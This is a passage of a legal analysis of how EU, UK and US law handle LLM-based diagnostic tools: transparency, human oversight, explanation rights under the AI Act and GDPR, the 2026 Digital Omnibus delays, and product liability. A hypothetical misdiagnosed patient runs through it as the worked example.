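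The word "interpret" in Article 13 is as ambiguous as "basis" in the American exemption. A doctor can interpret "pulmonary embolism, 87 percent" if she knows how often that figure is right, without knowing what produced it. *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the preamble, goes further; its aim is for hospitals and other users to understand how the system works. But a preamble only guides the reading of the law, and a user can understand in general how an LLM works without knowing why it gave one answer. Article 13 doesn't clearly require the maker to show that a written rationale is faithful.

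### Oversight by people who can say no

The duties in Article 14 concern the doctor. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override it, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias and links especially to systems that give people recommendations.

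Awareness is a weak requirement, since physicians trained to use AI in the Pakistani trial still did worse when the advice contained planted errors. An on-screen warning would probably help less than the training did.

Article 14 also makes a more demanding requirement, that makers design systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". A maker could test this by giving doctors cases with wrong advice and counting how often they keep their own correct answer. In the CORA study, doctors did so 65 percent of the time. The Act does not specify whether that is enough, and a notified body might accept a well-written manual instead of a trial. But the requirement gives a regulator grounds to request such a test and to ask why a maker chose a display that makes errors harder to catch.

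Hospitals also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, report serious incidents, and suspend a system they have reason to think is dangerous. The requirement for authority should help a junior doctor working alone at night, who may know that the program is wrong but not feel free to ignore it.

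### Who has a right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but Ruth probably can't use it. The right applies when a deployer, such as a hospital, makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, however, the right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which names sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices are high-risk under a different list, Annex I, so the right doesn't cover a diagnostic program that is high-risk only because it is a device.

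The AI Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them has the same limit. The Act therefore doesn't require Ruth's doctor to mention a diagnostic device, whereas Texas requires more disclosure.

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers some medical uses. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples, such as a system that decides who is eligible for a preventive screening, or one that sets priorities among patients in an emergency department "without performing clinical assessment". A patient could ask the hospital for an explanation if such a program moved her down the queue, but not if a diagnostic program misread her illness. Annex III itself lists only "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", so a lawyer could argue that a triage tool that also diagnoses falls under both Annex III and Annex I, which includes the medical device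 regulations, and the Act allows for such overlap.

This distinction makes some sense as legislation, because lawmakers wrote Annex III for decisions in which an institution grants or refuses something, and they may have assumed that patients already get explanations from their doctors. But doctors can explain only what they know, and Article 86 would not require the hospital to find out more.

### Data protection and the phone contract

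Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them and, if so, request "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right is older than the one in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, thinks Article 86 matters only where the GDPR right doesn't apply.

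On February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice explained what counts as meaningful information about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step of the computation would not be enough. A court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

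The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful, so a chatbot's paragraph doesn't qualify just because it is plausible. Nobody can yet state the principles by which an LLM reached an answer, but the second route is possible. Suppose the triage code in Ruth's record tipped the model towards pneumonia. The hospital could delete the code, run the case again several times and report the result. This is also close to the counterfactual explanation that patient proxies preferred, with the advantage of having been tested.

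The GDPR right to this information applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect the person. A doctor's diagnosis normally doesn't qualify, even if the doctor used a program. But in an earlier case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held in 2023 that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A patient might argue that a hospital whose doctors almost always follow the program owes an explanation for the same reason, though judges might not extend a ruling about lending to medicine.

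So Ruth's diagnosis can fall outside both rights. Article 86 excludes this kind of system, though it would otherwise cover a decision in which a human took part. The GDPR right applies to any system, but only when no human had a meaningful part in the decision.

Ruth also has a simpler right, to a copy of her medical records. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the first copy must be free, even if the patient wants it in order to sue. If her doctor pasted the model's answer into the record, the copy will include it.

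### New dates and a possible exit

Most of the AI Act's duties for medical devices are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed them. The rules for high-risk products, including devices, now start on August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027, and those for Annex III systems on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. Until then, Article 86 covers no systems, because the rules that define Annex III systems as high-risk don't yet apply.

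The delay is mainly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

The Omnibus also changed the duties themselves:

- By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where makers can skip AI Act requirements because product law, such as the MDR, protects people equally well. Articles 13 and 14 are among the candidates.
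- A system already on the market before the start date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. For LLM products this may not last long, since replacing the underlying model would presumably count. It also gives makers a reason to keep an old model.
- Makers and users of AI no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, only to take measures that support it. This duty already applies to hospitals.

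Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly give the EU more time. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, but someone who wanted them enforced could make the same complaint about the delay.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the medical device rules to make them the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. Parliament had tried to do this through the Omnibus, but the final compromise left it out. The Omnibus did make this change for machinery, so the Commission must now write the AI Act's requirements for makers, including transparency and oversight, into the machinery rules. The list of requirements to carry over does not include users' duties under Article 26 of the Act. If lawmakers did the same for devices, makers would still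 have to make oversight possible, but the AI Act would no longer require hospitals to provide a competent person to do it.

The revision would also relax the rule for classifying software, which could let some programs drop into the class that makers certify themselves.

According to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), several member states support a single framework, while some want firmer powers to set AI requirements within it. Parliament's health committee adopted its position in early December 2026, largely keeping the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations that would lose work under the proposal, warns that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act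 could create new risks for patients. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027 and must then agree a text with the Council.

### What an injured patient can demand

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product without proof of negligence. Member states must write it into national law.

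Its rules on evidence help an injured patient more than Article 86 does. If Ruth shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and Ruth shows that her account is likely. The preamble gives an example of such difficulty, which is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

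The Austrian social ministry writes in its manual for businesses on the right to explanation that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation (Sozialministerium, 2025). The directive partly removes that obstacle, since Ruth could win her claim without learning why the model was wrong.

One gap is that a patient normally has three years to sue after discovering the harm, but a hospital may delete its logs after six months unless another law requires it to keep them. The directive also excludes pure information from its definition of a product. In a 2021 case, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice for about three hours had a toxic reaction, but the Court of Justice held under the old rules that the newspaper was not a defective product.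 A chatbot company could argue that its bad advice is information too. Courts have not settled the question, but the argument is weaker for an LLM than for a newspaper because an LLM is software that computes an answer for one person. It is weaker still for a certified device.

### Three people with questions

Suppose an Austrian hospital buys a certified LLM tool that went on sale in January 2027. Ruth arrives short of breath in March, and the software has added its usual triage code to her record. The tool's output is "pneumonia", her doctor agrees, and Ruth goes home with antibiotics. Two days later, another doctor finds the clot, but part of her lung is permanently damaged.

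| Who asks | For what | From whom | Position in March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A copy of her record, with any model output in it | Hospital | Available, free the first time |
| Ruth | The procedure and principles applied to her data | Hospital | Only if the decision counts as automated |
| Ruth | An Article 86 explanation | Hospital | No, and not later either for a purely diagnostic device |
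| Ruth | Test results, known failures and other relevant evidence | Maker, through a court | Available if her claim is plausible |
| Doctor | Instructions, limits and intended patients | Maker, through the hospital | Partly, under the MDR; in more detail under Article 13 if the tool's design changes significantly after August 2028 |
| Doctor | Training, support and authority to reject the output | Hospital | Some AI literacy measures; the rest if the tool's design changes significantly after August 2028 |
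| Maker | Documentation of the underlying model's abilities and limits | Company behind the model | Available for newer models |
| Maker | Relevant evidence that Ruth holds, and protection of trade secrets | Court | Available once she sues |

The AI Act gives device makers a right to information about the underlying model, and the Omnibus left that part of the Act largely in place. Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models have had to document them for the firms that build on them, with exceptions for some open models. The FDA has only suggested a voluntary file, which device makers wouldn't see.

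None of these requests would automatically reveal the triage code. Ruth could find the code in her record but would have no reason to suspect it. The most promising route is for an expert in the lawsuit who knows to remove the code to do so and run the model again, which would require the maker's cooperation or a court order.

### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its device rules date from 2002, derive from older EU directives, and often let makers certify decision-support software themselves. Great Britain also accepts many devices with an EU certificate, so a British hospital may use a program that a notified body has examined or one that only its maker has checked.

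The MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new framework, and planned to publish its recommendations in 2026. The recommendations are not binding until the regulator or ministers act on them, so existing law still applies to patients.

British data protection law still resembles the GDPR on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. People subject to a significant decision of that kind can ask for information, a human review and a chance to contest it. Ploug and Holm would support the right to contest, but again it doesn't cover a diagnosis that a doctor genuinely made. British courts may take C-203/22 into account but don't have to follow it.

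The law on consent may help Ruth more. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives, and that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant. When the software labels the patch in Ruth's lung as cancer, she has to stop a blood thinner for the biopsy. A reasonable person in her position would want to know how often that label is wrong, but would be less likely to need to know how the program works.

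### The American test and the European duties

Both systems rely on a doctor who can overrule the software. In the United States, software can fall outside device law if the doctor can review the basis of its recommendations, and the maker then has no duty to prove to the FDA that it works. In the EU, making that review possible is one of several duties, and the maker still needs evidence and usually a certificate. A tool that answers the follow-up clinic's question about Ruth's blood thinner, with guideline citations, might therefore reach American hospitals without a regulator seeing it, while a notified body would have to assess it before it reached European ones.

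The American test already rewards makers for showing their sources in products that doctors use. The main strength of the European approach is that it doesn't depend on doctors opening links to those sources, given how often physicians gave up right answers in the experiments. But it is slower and more expensive. The Council of the European Union acknowledges that device shortages and withdrawals came after the current rules were introduced. If certified tools come late or not at all, European doctors can turn to general chatbots, which have had no medical evaluation and whose makers don't have to give them the information in Article 13.

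Liability for errors also differs. An American developer can argue that the doctor was supposed to check the advice. Under the EU directive, a doctor's failure to catch a mistake doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the patient, although the maker may be able to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. This rule fits the evidence that careful, trained doctors miss some errors, and it gives the maker a financial reason to find out how many.
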